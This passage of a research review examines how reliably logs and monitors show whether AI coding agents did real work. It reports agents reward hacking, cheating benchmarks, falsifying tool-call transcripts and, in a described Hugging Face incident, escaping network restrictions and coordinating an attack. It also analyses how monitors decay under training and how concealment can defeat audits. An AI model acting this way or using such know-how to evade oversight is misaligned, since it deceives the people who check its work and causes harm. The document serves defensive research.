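| Five points, run 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five points, run 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| Single point, run 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Single point, run 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
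| Single point, run 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The median score was zero in all six monitored runs, even though the model cheated on most problems in three of them and far less in the other three. Using the mean would not have helped, because with the single-point version the run with the most cheating had the lowest mean score.

The training method made low scores easy to reach. It penalised a solution only if its score was above the average for its group of eight, so it kept pushing scores down without a fixed target. A different penalty might produce fewer misleading zeros. Three runs per version are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but they do show that the same score can accompany very different behaviour.

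Zhou and Tao also trained three runs against a probe. Its scores were almost exactly zero from the first recorded step, though the model cheated in more than 95% of solutions in every run. The researchers had validated the probe at one position in the text but read it at another, where it gave almost no signal, so the low scores weren't evidence of evasion. An operator who saw only the scores could have concluded that the model was behaving well, without realising that the monitor was broken.

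### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of telemetry can point out that Goodhart's law does not degrade all signals equally. Under the same penalty weight, one of Jiang and colleagues' detectors kept an AUROC of 0.98 while another fell to 0.14. But these experiments were short and used small models, and Jiang and colleagues warn that longer training or stronger models may defeat a detector faster.

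Some evidence of missing work should also remain reliable once agents are optimised against it. In OverclaimBench, agents almost never reported a defect without having received the lines needed to find it. Training can teach an agent to open every file, which would make the file-read log weaker evidence of a proper review, but the agent still could not find a defect in text it never received. If a step is truly necessary, its absence therefore remains strong evidence that the work was not completed.

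Another reply is that a monitor kept out of training faces less pressure. Most companies that use agents don't train them, and their logs may never influence a model. The evidence is mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained a model against the word-pattern classifier, and HackTrace, which was kept out of that training, still flagged 96% of the cheats. But when Wong and colleagues trained against one LLM judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges kept out of training fell by 30% to 34%.

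One possible explanation is that the monitors relied on different kinds of evidence. Wong and colleagues' judges all used the same text, so a change that misled one could mislead the others. HackTrace used the model's internal activity, and the word-pattern classifier used the finished code. If this explanation is right, keeping a monitor out of training helps most when its evidence also differs from the signals used in training. A system-level log might then stay informative about agents trained on their transcripts, but none of these studies tested that.

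A third reply is that a separate check can reveal a signal's decay before it does much harm. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, the hidden tests immediately distinguished runs that the monitor scored alike. A company could likewise check a sample of its agents' work. Suppose it thoroughly checks 200 runs and finds 160 genuine and 40 hollow. If 152 of the genuine runs and 2 of the hollow ones show the signal, the likelihood ratio is 19. If 24 of the hollow runs show the signal in a later sample with otherwise identical counts, the ratio has fallen to about 1.6, and the company should stop relying on the signal.

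Developers have to avoid choosing models or prompts by the results of the separate check, or it becomes another target. The check also has to be thorough. Zhou and Tao had only two hidden tests per problem, and they note that a sufficiently broad shortcut could pass both.

### An experiment on system-level signals

None of these four training studies rewarded or penalised records of files, processes or network connections. They show that optimisation can ruin some signals drawn from text and from a model's internal activity, but not how quickly it would ruin a kernel log. The older work on system calls shows that people can deliberately imitate normal records, but it doesn't address the effects of training.

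An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train a coding agent on bug-fix tasks with visible tests, while a recorder that the agent could not alter logged its activity. They would compare several rewards:

- passing the visible tests only
- passing the tests and producing a cheap system-level signal, such as opening the relevant files
- passing the tests and producing a more demanding one, such as running the tests after the last edit in a process that loads the changed code
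- passing the tests and producing the equivalent entries in the harness's log

Each version would need at least ten training runs, since Zhou and Tao's results varied so much across three runs. It would also need several reward weights, because Jiang and colleagues found that a weak penalty can fail even when its detector is accurate. The tasks should include some that the agent can rarely solve honestly, where hollow work has the greatest advantage.

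At regular intervals, the researchers would use hidden tests and human review to classify the agent's runs as genuine or hollow, and then calculate the likelihood ratio of the rewarded signal. They would also calculate it for signals that were not part of the reward, to find out whether training against one signal also weakens others.

If the ratio for the demanding signal fell towards 1 as fast as the ratio for the harness's log, system-level records would have the same weakness, and their only remaining advantage would be resistance to tampering. If the demanding signal's ratio stayed high while the ratio for opening files fell sharply, the difficulty of producing a signal would matter more than where it is recorded. If the ratios fell only for signals in the reward, companies could keep using system-level records as evidence as long as nobody trained or selected agents on them.

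## Whether an agent can alter the record of its own work

The proposed experiment depends on a recorder that the agent cannot alter, and many agents in use don't have one. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Operating systems have long had ways to restrict who can change their logs.

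A record has integrity if it still contains what its writer put in it. The four positions divide first over whether an agent's record has integrity. Reading a transcript carefully is wasted effort if the agent could have edited it, and an end-state check fails if the agent can change the tests. People who favour system-level records have the easiest answer, since they try to put the recorder beyond the agent's reach from the start. This protection only partly satisfies sceptics, because the models in the training experiments earned good scores from monitors without altering any log.

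### Who writes, stores and configures a record

How easily an agent could alter a record depends on who writes it, where it is stored and who controls the settings that determine what it includes. The common records rank as follows, from easiest to hardest to alter:

| Record | Writer | Storage | Who configures it | What the agent would need to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | The agent | The conversation | The agent | Nothing |
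| Harness log in the agent's workspace | The harness | Files beside the agent's own work | The user, sometimes through files in the same workspace | Ordinary write access |
| Host or kernel log | The operating system | Protected files, or another machine | An administrator | Administrator rights, or access to the other machine |
| Log of an outside service | The service the agent acted on | The service's own systems | The service's operator | Control of those systems |

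A harness log is harder for the agent to alter if the harness sends it to storage that the agent cannot reach. In the bug-fix job, the hardest record to alter would be the code-hosting service's log of the push. That log could show that a commit arrived and when, but not whether anyone had tested it.

The provider, like the agent, may have a reason to change a log. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore grades evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest party that could not have altered it unnoticed. The agent's own account gets 0. The provider's logs get 1, because the agent could not alter them unnoticed but the provider could. Signed logs with an outside witness get 2, because any later change would be detectable. Grade 3 requires attested execution, in which special hardware certifies which program produced the record, so the provider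 cannot invent entries in the first place.

An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. A developer checking an agent's bug fix has no reason to falsify the logs, so grade 1 may be enough. A customer who pays another company for work done by agents has reason to ask for a higher grade.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and disclosed it on July 16. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later. Hugging Face's own evidence had established that an attack took place, but not whose agents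 were behind it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found another way to produce the expected answers, but thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. The attack grew out of efforts to learn how the scorer worked.

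METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. It found no sign that agents had changed earlier entries in those transcripts during the period it studied. Some agents could edit log files in their own workspaces, but realised that these were not the authoritative record.

The 96 transcripts show that current agents may falsify records when they expect to be checked. In this case nobody was going to check, because OpenAI's scorer did not examine how agents had obtained their answers. The transcripts can't show how often agents do this in ordinary work, because they came from agents that had joined the message board during tests of hacking ability, and METR expects that its search missed some cases.

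### When audits deter and when they encourage concealment

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use economic theory to model an agent that chooses between an authorised action and a violation. An agent that chooses the violation also chooses how much to conceal it. The provider sets the probability of an audit and the penalty for a detected violation. Because the provider also writes the agent's training objective, it can make the penalty much larger than the reward for the task.

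In a simplified version, the agent's expected gain from a violation is

g − k − a × d × s

where g is what it gains compared with the authorised action, k is the cost of concealment, a is the probability of an audit, d is the probability that an audit detects the violation despite the concealment, and s is the penalty. Audits deter the agent if this sum is zero or less for every level of concealment it could choose. Rearranging gives the audit rate that the provider needs:

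a ≥ [largest value of (g − k) ÷ d] ÷ s

Suppose an agent cannot fix a bug. It can stop and admit this, which earns nothing, or submit a fix that only appears to work, which earns 10 points but risks a 100-point penalty. These figures are invented.

| Concealment | Cost (k) | Chance that an audit detects it (d) | (g − k) ÷ d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 11.1 |
| Some | 2 | 50% | 16 |
| Heavy | 6 | 10% | 40 |

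The largest value is 40, so with a penalty of 100 points the provider has to audit 40 ÷ 100 = 40% of runs. If it raises the penalty to 1,000 points, it only has to audit 4%. Rare audits with severe penalties can therefore work when some evidence always survives.

Below the required rate, more auditing changes how the agent cheats. With the penalty at 100 points, its expected gains are:

| Audit rate | No concealment | Some | Heavy | Agent's best choice | Chance that the provider catches it |
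|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 | Violate openly | 3.6% |
| 8% | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 | Conceal a little | 4.0% |
| 20% | −8.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | Conceal heavily | 2.0% |
| 50% | −35.0 | −17.0 | −1.0 | Admit failure | No violation |

Raising the audit rate from 8% to 20% halves the chance of catching this agent, because the agent switches to heavy concealment. More auditing can still deter agents with less to gain, and one that gained only 5 points from the violation would stop once the rate reached 6%. But if detections fall as a provider audits more, the provider cannot tell from that alone whether agents are violating less or concealing more.

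The result changes if the agent can erase the evidence. Suppose it gives up 7 points to do so. Then d is zero, the penalty term disappears, and the agent gains 10 − 7 = 3 points. Neither auditing every run nor setting the penalty at a million points would deter it.

The provider then has to make erasure lose the agent more than 10 points or reduce what the agent gains from the violation. It can reduce the gain by rewarding the agent for admitting that it cannot do the task. If an honest admission earned 4 points, the violation would earn the agent only 6 points more than admitting, and erasing the evidence would leave it 1 point worse off. The audit rate needed to deter the other three options would also fall, from 40% to 8%.

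Audits also fail if the agent can find out in advance whether one is coming. If the agent gives up 1 point to find out, and gains 10 points by violating only when no audit is due, its expected gain is (1 − a) × 10 − 1, where a is the audit rate. This stays positive until the audit rate reaches 90%, however large the penalty. Rare audits are the most vulnerable because the agent will usually learn that it can violate safely.

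Gans and Holden use these conditions to explain the Hugging Face incident. They argue that the evidence of the main violation withstood the attempts to alter it, but that the penalty and the timing failed. The agents expected at worst to lose credit for a task that many of them could not complete anyway, and OpenAI had set the scorer in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it. On this account, better-protected logs would not have been enough to prevent the incident.

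The model predicts what a calculating agent would do, without measuring real agents' behaviour. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change an agent's choices, and that an agent may give up nothing to conceal something if it uses the provider's resources. Most companies that use agents cannot set training penalties, but they can control which evidence survives and whether their instructions make it acceptable to admit failure.

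### Protections and their assumptions

The simplest protection is to run the recorder under an account that the agent cannot control. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that moves permission checks and their log off the agent's machine, so that the machine holds neither the keys nor the rules. Separating privileges assumes that the agent cannot gain more of them. During the Hugging Face incident, agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal software repositories, so a company should test that assumption against agents as capable as the ones it uses.

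Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. If the storage is on another machine, an agent that takes over its own machine cannot alter entries already sent there. It can still interfere with entries that have not been sent, and readers have to trust whoever runs the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside an organisation's own systems still requires outsiders to trust that organisation.

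A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. In aiAuthZ, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

Suppose the log of the bug-fix job contains an edit, a failed test run and a commit, in that order. If someone changed the failed run to a pass, its hash, computed with a standard function such as SHA-256, would no longer match the one stored with the commit. Deleting the run would leave a gap in the numbering.

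*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain that also uses a secret key. The paper applied five kinds of tampering 100 times each to ten-entry logs, and the chain exposed all 500 attempts. This mostly confirms that the software works as designed, since detection follows from the mathematics as long as the key stays secret.

If a hash-chained log uses no secret key, someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for agents that design genetic sequences, acknowledges that its own log has this limit. It adds that the chain remains valid if its last entries are removed. An auditor therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source that the log's owner does not control.

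A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything that happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents one such logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes testing completeness separately, by comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write.

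*Hearsay* (2026) describes a way to check a harness's record when the harness may be the source of false entries. A program outside the harness's control logs every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. A short script then compares this outside log with the harness's own record. The harness has omitted anything that appears only in the outside log, and has fabricated or rewritten anything that appears only in its own record. The script matters because examiners who received only the two logs answered questions about the run no better than before.

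Zhao works through a similar comparison with invented records. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao first narrows this to emails with attachments sent in one month under one version of the firm's policy, then compares three logs, from the agent, the server that records approvals and the gateway that delivers mail:

- For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the approval came first. This email met the policy.
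- For another, the agent's log shows that the user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim.
- For a third, the agent's log names no approval, and the server has lost its records for that hour. Nobody can tell whether this email met the policy.

One confirmed exception disproves a claim about every email, but supporting the claim requires reliable records of all of them. In the bug-fix job, the developer could compare the harness's log with the kernel's log and the code-hosting service's record of the push. A test run that appeared only in the harness's log would need an explanation.

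Comparing records works best when they don't fail for the same reasons. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the chance that two reviewers both miss a fault, and it applies equally to two logs that might both miss an event. If each misses it with probability p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two logs each miss 10% of events and their misses are independent, both will miss the same event 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1, the second log records no event that the first missed. Misses could be highly correlated when both logs pass through the same faulty connection to reach storage, even if different programs wrote them.

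Missing records need their own rule, and Zhao's is to call the claim undecidable and name the missing record. This protects honest agents, whose records may disappear because of a crash or a network fault. But if a missing record never had consequences, a dishonest agent would have a reason to delete its records. In Gans and Holden's model, such deletion would count as erasing the evidence.

A company can close this gap by numbering log entries and checking the work itself whenever one is missing. Suppose entries go missing in 2% of runs where the agent completed the work and 10% of runs where it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so a missing entry would lower confidence that the work was completed from 80% to 44%, which is a good reason to check the work again but not to impose a penalty.

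### Accurate records of hollow work

Even a log that nobody can alter may mislead a reader about what it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and recorded a hash of what each returned. It excluded 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, the tool had stopped at exactly its size limit. A hash of a partial reading is correct, and the company could have had it signed and witnessed, but it is evidence only about the part the tool read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out.

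The same thing could happen in the bug-fix job if a harness kept only the first part of a long test output and the failures came later. Even a complete, accurate and tamper-proof log could record hollow completion if the tests passed but none of them tried an empty password.

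## Which signals separate real work from imitation

Even if the log of the bug-fix job is complete and unaltered, an observer still has to ask whether the fix works, because many of the logged signals could have appeared without a working fix.

The table applies the earlier tests of tampering, effort and relevance to each kind of signal. The effort ratings are rough.

| Signal | Can the agent tamper with the recorder? | How it could appear without the work | Effort to imitate | Most useful for showing |
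|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads | Not if the kernel records them | The agent opens files and ignores their contents | Very low | That the agent skipped something, when a read is missing |
| File writes | Not if the kernel records them | The agent changes the right file in the wrong way | Low | What changed, and when |
| Test and build processes | Not if the kernel records them | The tests are too weak, or the agent ignores a failure | Low | That a check ran on the final version |
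| Network destinations | Not if a separate gateway records them | The agent contacts the expected service and doesn't use the reply | Low | A questionable source, when the agent contacts one |
| Tool-call counts and order | Not if the harness stores them elsewhere | The agent goes through the usual steps mechanically | Very low for counts, higher for order | That steps happened in the right sequence |
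| Time and compute | Not if the host measures them | Repeated or failed attempts use as much as successful ones | Low | That an expensive step never ran, when use is too low |
| Reasoning text | The agent writes the text itself | The agent describes work it hasn't done | Very low | Intent, when the agent states a plan to take a shortcut |
| End state | Not if the check runs elsewhere | The agent copies an answer or satisfies a weak check | From low to as much as the work itself | That the task is complete |

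Researchers have measured some of these signals by comparing runs that succeeded with runs that failed or cheated.

### Opening and editing the right files

As the reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied showed, an agent can read a file and still miss the defect in it.

Edits have a similar weakness. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. Twelve of the bugs needed no more than ten changes in a single file, but no agent fixed any of them. The best agent on each bug found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten.

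In 10 of the 12 cases, the agent misjudged where or how broadly the code needed to change. For example, one bug made a plotting library double a figure's resolution whenever someone saved and reloaded it. The agent changed four files that control how figures appear on screen, whereas the developers' fix changed three lines in the code that saves them. The agents' patches for these bugs compiled and passed the agents' own tests. A file log would have shown sensible reads, plausible edits and a successful test run.

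File reads can be stronger evidence about legitimacy, because some files have no legitimate use in a task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adapts 89 command-line tasks to detect when an agent opens a hidden solution or hidden tests. Every flag corresponds to a real access. But agents can cheat in ways the benchmark doesn't track, so its reported cheating rates are lower bounds, and an unflagged run isn't necessarily legitimate.

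### Tests, order and effort

Testing separates good runs from bad ones less well than one might expect. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent at Microsoft Research and compared its successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same tasks. They kept 1,415 groups of attempts in which some passed the hidden tests and others failed. All attempts in a group used the same task and model version, so neither could explain the difference in results.

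| Behaviour | How much more common it was in passing attempts |
|---|---|
| Running a test after the last edit | 8.1 percentage points |
| Using confident language at the end | 7.0 points |
| Completing an edit and then a test | 6.1 points |
| Running any test | 5.3 points |
| Inspecting code before the first edit | Almost no difference |
| Planning, diagnosis, doubt or an intention to verify in the reasoning | At most 1.7 points either way |

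Confident language appeared in 65.1% of failed attempts and, by inference, in about 72.1% of successful ones. The likelihood ratio is 72.1 ÷ 65.1, or about 1.1, so seeing confident language would raise an observer's confidence that an attempt succeeded from 80% to only 82%.

Testing after the last edit had the largest difference, but its ratio may also be small. If half of the failed attempts had done it, the ratio would be 58.1 ÷ 50, or about 1.2. Kim and colleagues warn that these are associations, so making an agent run more tests would not necessarily make it succeed more often.

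A signal also becomes less informative as it becomes more common. Over FrogNano's training, the share of runs on SWE-bench Verified that included some form of verification rose from 53.4% to 94.3%. The share of bugs fixed rose from 39.4% to 61.6%. Even if every successful run had included verification, the share of failed runs that included it must have been about

(94.3 − 61.6) ÷ (100 − 61.6) = 85%

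The likelihood ratio could therefore be at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2. The training rewarded passing the hidden tests and, later, shorter answers, but never verification. A signal can thus become almost universal without anyone optimising for it. Signals can also decay when developers train against a detector.

These figures compare successful runs with failed ones, and many of the failed runs were probably honest attempts. The ratio for hollow completion could therefore be higher or lower.

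*Beyond Resolution Rates* found that agents that waited longer before their first edit fixed more bugs (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), as did agents that spent more of their steps on validation (0.50). These figures compare different agents, so they don't establish that the order of steps matters. A capable model might read more before editing and also fix more bugs without one causing the other. FrogNano's results support that explanation, since inspection before the first edit made almost no difference when the same model attempted the same task.

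One agent in the study by Mehtiyev and Assunção fixed 78% of the bugs while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation. A rule that rejected every untested change would have rejected much of this agent's correct work.

The length of a run is even harder to interpret. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But hard bugs take more steps, and agents also fail on them more often. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents on the same bug, the successful agents took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6.

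FrogNano's training history also shows that the number of steps an agent takes isn't a reliable sign of how good its work is. After the first round of training, the share of bugs it fixed rose from 39.4% to 48.2%, while its average run fell from 37.8 steps to 20.1. After the fifth round, it fixed 61.6% and averaged 62.9 steps.

Some actions late in a task may be more useful signals. *Gym-Anything* (2026) compares 701 successful and 2,280 failed runs by agents that use ordinary software. A step that saved or exported the work appeared in 52% of successful runs and 33% of failed ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Agents abandoned the main program for a different tool in 19% of successful runs and 38% of failed ones, a ratio of 0.5. These ratios are further from 1 than FrogNano's, but the comparison doesn't hold the task fixed, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference. A language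 model identified the patterns, which adds some uncertainty.

The content of a check may matter more than its timing. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) finds that successful coding runs include a substantive verification step between making the change and declaring the task complete. A process log alone can't show whether the step was substantive.

### Looking up a record that cannot settle the claim

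An agent that consults a record before making a claim looks more trustworthy than one that doesn't. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such an agent's claims are also more accurate. In the 20 simulations studied, agents based on 13 models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. They could trade with one another and exchanged 2,583 emails. A language model picked out the factual claims in the emails, and a program compared them with the simulator's log.

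In 755 of the emails, the agent made at least one claim that it could have settled with its own tools. In only 20.5% of those emails had it checked at least one such claim immediately before sending. There was also no sign that checking improved accuracy. Among claims that followed a relevant check, 44.1% were false, compared with 29.1% of the others, though the difference was not statistically significant after Li and colleagues adjusted for the model and the type of claim.

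Most of the false claims concerned past payments or product transfers, and the two raise different problems:

- **Payments.** The agents' banking tool listed recent transactions and could have settled all 137 false claims about payments. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read the list within the previous simulated day and still got the facts wrong.
- **Transfers.** No tool could directly settle the 70 false claims about transfers, because the inventory tools showed current stock but not past deliveries. Agents had nevertheless looked at the inventory immediately before 51.4% of the false transfer claims, compared with 15.9% of the true ones.

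For transfers, the likelihood ratio of a lookup is 15.9 ÷ 51.4, or about 0.3, so an auditor who saw the lookup should have trusted the claim less. Li and colleagues could not tell whether agents misunderstood the stock figures or looked at them because they were already unsure. The results don't establish that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

The same mistake could occur in the bug-fix job if the agent checked the commit history on its own machine and then reported that the fix had reached the server. The log would contain a real check that looks relevant, but local history can't show whether the push succeeded. An auditor therefore has to ask whether the record could settle the claim, and then whether it supports the claim. Even if it does, the agent may not have used what it found, as with the research agents in which Ma and colleagues reported "tool-call hacking".

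Lookups are better evidence when the auditor knows which ones a task requires. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested agents in ten configurations of model and harness. In one group of tasks, the agent acted before finishing its investigation in 37% to 67% of the runs where it acted at all. When the agent finished investigating first, the action succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten configurations. For a simple action, a log of all the necessary lookups in the right order can therefore be good evidence of completed work, but workflows with several steps failed in more varied ways.

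### How BenchShield follows work to a score

Most of the signals so far describe what the agent did. *BenchShield* instead describes a system that follows the agent's work until it becomes a benchmark score. It divides each run into six stages:

setup → agent's work → handoff → grading → score collection → release

If the bug-fix job were a benchmark task, setup would create a machine with the faulty application on it. The agent would edit the code, and the handoff would pass only the edited code to the grader, which would run hidden tests. The benchmark would then collect the score, release any logs and feedback, and reset the machine for the next run.

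BenchShield checks six structural conditions along this path and one semantic condition:

| Condition | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Observation integrity | The agent cannot see protected material, such as hidden answers |
| Authority integrity | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader |
| Handoff integrity | Only the declared deliverables pass from the agent to the grader |
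| Reward provenance | The reported score comes from the grader's own output |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result never counts as a pass |
| Release and reset integrity | Logs, feedback and leftover files do not reveal protected material or affect later runs |
| Semantic adequacy | A result that the grader accepts means what the benchmark intended |

The benchmark's infrastructure can produce evidence about the six structural conditions, such as which files reached the grader. Judging semantic adequacy requires interpreting that evidence, which BenchShield assigns to a team of LLM auditors. Each auditor sees only the evidence for its own question. The auditors' labels can affect the verdict on a run but cannot change the structural record.

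To study how agents cheat, the researchers selected 456 runs with sufficiently complete records from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three people reviewed each run independently and resolved their disagreements afterwards. They found reward hacking in 314 of the runs, or 69%. The collection includes cheating that prompts had deliberately encouraged, so this rate does not estimate how often agents cheat in general.

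The 314 runs contained 419 episodes of reward hacking. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents had often done legitimate work beforehand, so a long record of reading, editing and testing does not rule out that the agent got its score by cheating.

The researchers then tested whether BenchShield could tell an agent that used a shortcut from one that only had one available. They chose 60 tasks that required evidence from the run itself and tried to create three kinds of run for each. Of the 180 possible cases, 144 could run.

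| Kind of run | Clean | Shortcut available, no sign of use | Violation | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with no shortcut available | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, with a shortcut available | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Cheating | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield gave a verdict in 126 cases (87.5%), and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. Its accuracy was still 95% (87 of 92 verdicts) when the easiest runs, those with no shortcut available, were excluded.

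In a separate test, the researchers gave an LLM judge the task, the transcript and the score, but no evidence from the infrastructure. On a sample of 40 cheating and honest runs, the judge's accuracy was 36%. When the researchers took the majority of three verdicts on each run, it missed 65% of the cheating runs and wrongly accused 62.5% of the honest ones.

On tasks with a shortcut available, BenchShield found no sign of its use in 37 of 50 honest runs and 2 of 60 cheating runs, a likelihood ratio of about 22 in favour of honest work. The transcript judge cleared 37.5% of honest runs and 65% of cheating ones, a ratio of about 0.6, so reversing its verdicts would have made them more accurate.

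The comparison is probably biased towards BenchShield. Its cheating runs were replays of runs that people had already labelled, and its honest runs either executed the benchmark's own solution or came from an agent told to follow the honest route. Agents in ordinary use may produce more ambiguous records, for example by starting a shortcut and then abandoning it. The transcript judge was also tested on a different sample.

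BenchShield took the agent's actions from the stream of tool calls because its recorder could not capture them directly, so the result is not evidence for kernel logs in particular. Its advantage was that it also had information about what the grader received, what the grader ran and where the score came from, much of which never appears in an agent's transcript.

An attempted shortcut may have nothing to do with the score. The reviewers could not match 43% of the episodes to a known weakness in the task. In about half of those cases, their notes described attempts that relied on a workspace feature the grader ignored. A transcript could show what the agent tried but not whether the attempt could have worked.

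### An honest answer and a copied one

In one BenchShield task, an agent must group noisy telecom billing records by customer. In one run, the agent wrote a program that matched the records. In another, it found a public copy of the task, downloaded the correct groupings and converted them into the required format. Both runs received the same score.

No test of the finished file could reliably distinguish real work from imitation, because the file contains no record of how the agent produced it. A network log could show that the agent downloaded files, but the task allowed internet access, so someone would still have to recognise that those files contained the answers rather than ordinary reference material.

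Treating every suspicious action as cheating would produce many false accusations. When Kim and colleagues searched 2,499 FrogNano runs for cheating, simple rules flagged 546 for actions such as downloading from a code-hosting site, looking through a project's history or editing tests. An LLM judge confirmed reward hacking in 31 of those, or 5.7%. In most of the others, the agent was doing ordinary work, such as checking old versions to find out when a bug appeared. Kim and colleagues deliberately made the rules broad because a more careful review would follow.

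Isolation is another possible remedy, since it can prevent an agent from reaching protected material in the first place. The BenchShield researchers examined six mechanisms, each on its own, and asked how many vulnerable tasks it would have made safe:

- Running the grader in a separate environment removed the problem in 82% to 95% of the tasks with weaknesses in observation, authority, handoff or reward provenance.
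- Hiding the grader's files until grading achieved most of the same improvement in observation integrity.
- Running the agent as an ordinary user without special rights removed roughly half of the weaknesses in observation and authority.
- Making task files read-only removed about a third of the weaknesses in authority.
- Blocking the network and restricting system calls each removed only about 2%, because most of the cheating happened inside the agent's own environment.

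None of the six fixed any case of poor semantic adequacy or failure handling. Isolation controls what an agent can see or change. Semantic adequacy depends on whether the grader's standard matches the purpose of the task, and that standard stays the same wherever the grader runs. If a benchmark is meant to measure record matching but its grader checks only the finished groups, the grader will accept copied groups from any source. Blocking the network might stop one download, but the grader still could not detect copying. In the bug-fix job, keeping the tests on another machine would stop the agent from editing them, but would not add a missing test for empty passwords.

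Better tests can fix the password example, but the billing task also needs evidence of how the agent reached its answer. BenchShield therefore attaches a question to the submitted file, asking whether the agent inferred the groups from the records or copied them from published labels. An auditor must answer it using evidence from the run.

Two other runs show how little the structure of a record may reveal. In one, an agent had to run a language model on mathematics problems and report the model's accuracy, but it assembled the results from the answer key. In the other, an agent had to plan movements for a simulated robot but submitted a program that made the simulation easier during grading.

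In both runs, the agent wrote only to files it was allowed to change, so it broke none of the structural conditions. The auditors found the cheating by reading the agent's submissions and its edits to those files. A process log or a record of compute might also have exposed the mathematics case, because running a language model leaves obvious traces. Either would have been much less useful in the robot case, where the agent really had written and delivered a program.

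### Detection without the agent's commentary

A judge that reads a transcript may be responding to what an agent did or to how it described its actions. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They collected 3,632 runs in which agents cheated on command-line tasks and 2,352 in which agents completed tasks legitimately. The most common kind of cheating, found in 2,243 runs, was a solution that passed every test but contained no meaningful logic, which is close to a standard example of hollow completion.

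The researchers prepared three versions of each cheating run and asked GPT-5.4 to score how suspicious each one was. They measured how well the scores separated cheating runs from honest ones (AUROC, also called AUC) and how many cheating runs GPT-5.4 would catch at a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs.

| What the judge could read | AUC | Cheating runs caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
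| The original run | 0.97 | 82% |
| Commentary rewritten to remove explicit references to cheating | 0.95 | 62% |
| Only actions and observations | 0.92 | 44% |

The share of cheating runs that the judge caught fell by almost half, a larger drop than the fall in AUC suggests. AUC averages performance over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag far too many honest agents. At the 5% threshold, the judge flagged original cheating runs about 16 times as often as honest ones, but only about nine times as often when it saw just actions and observations. That is still useful evidence, but a monitor that relied on it would miss more than half of the cheating.

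The honest runs received the same average score in all three comparisons, which suggests that the judge scored them only once, with their commentary intact. If so, the last comparison was between cheating runs without commentary and honest runs with it. The missing commentary could have affected the scores independently of what the agents did.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) re-analysed the data and found a more serious reason to doubt the highest scores. The agents had cheated because a prompt told them to look for ways to pass without solving the task, and that prompt was still visible in the original runs. A classifier that only counted words in the first two actions reached an AUC of about 0.97. Rewriting the commentary did not remove every clue, as 34.3% of the rewritten runs still referred to the agent's assignment to cheat.

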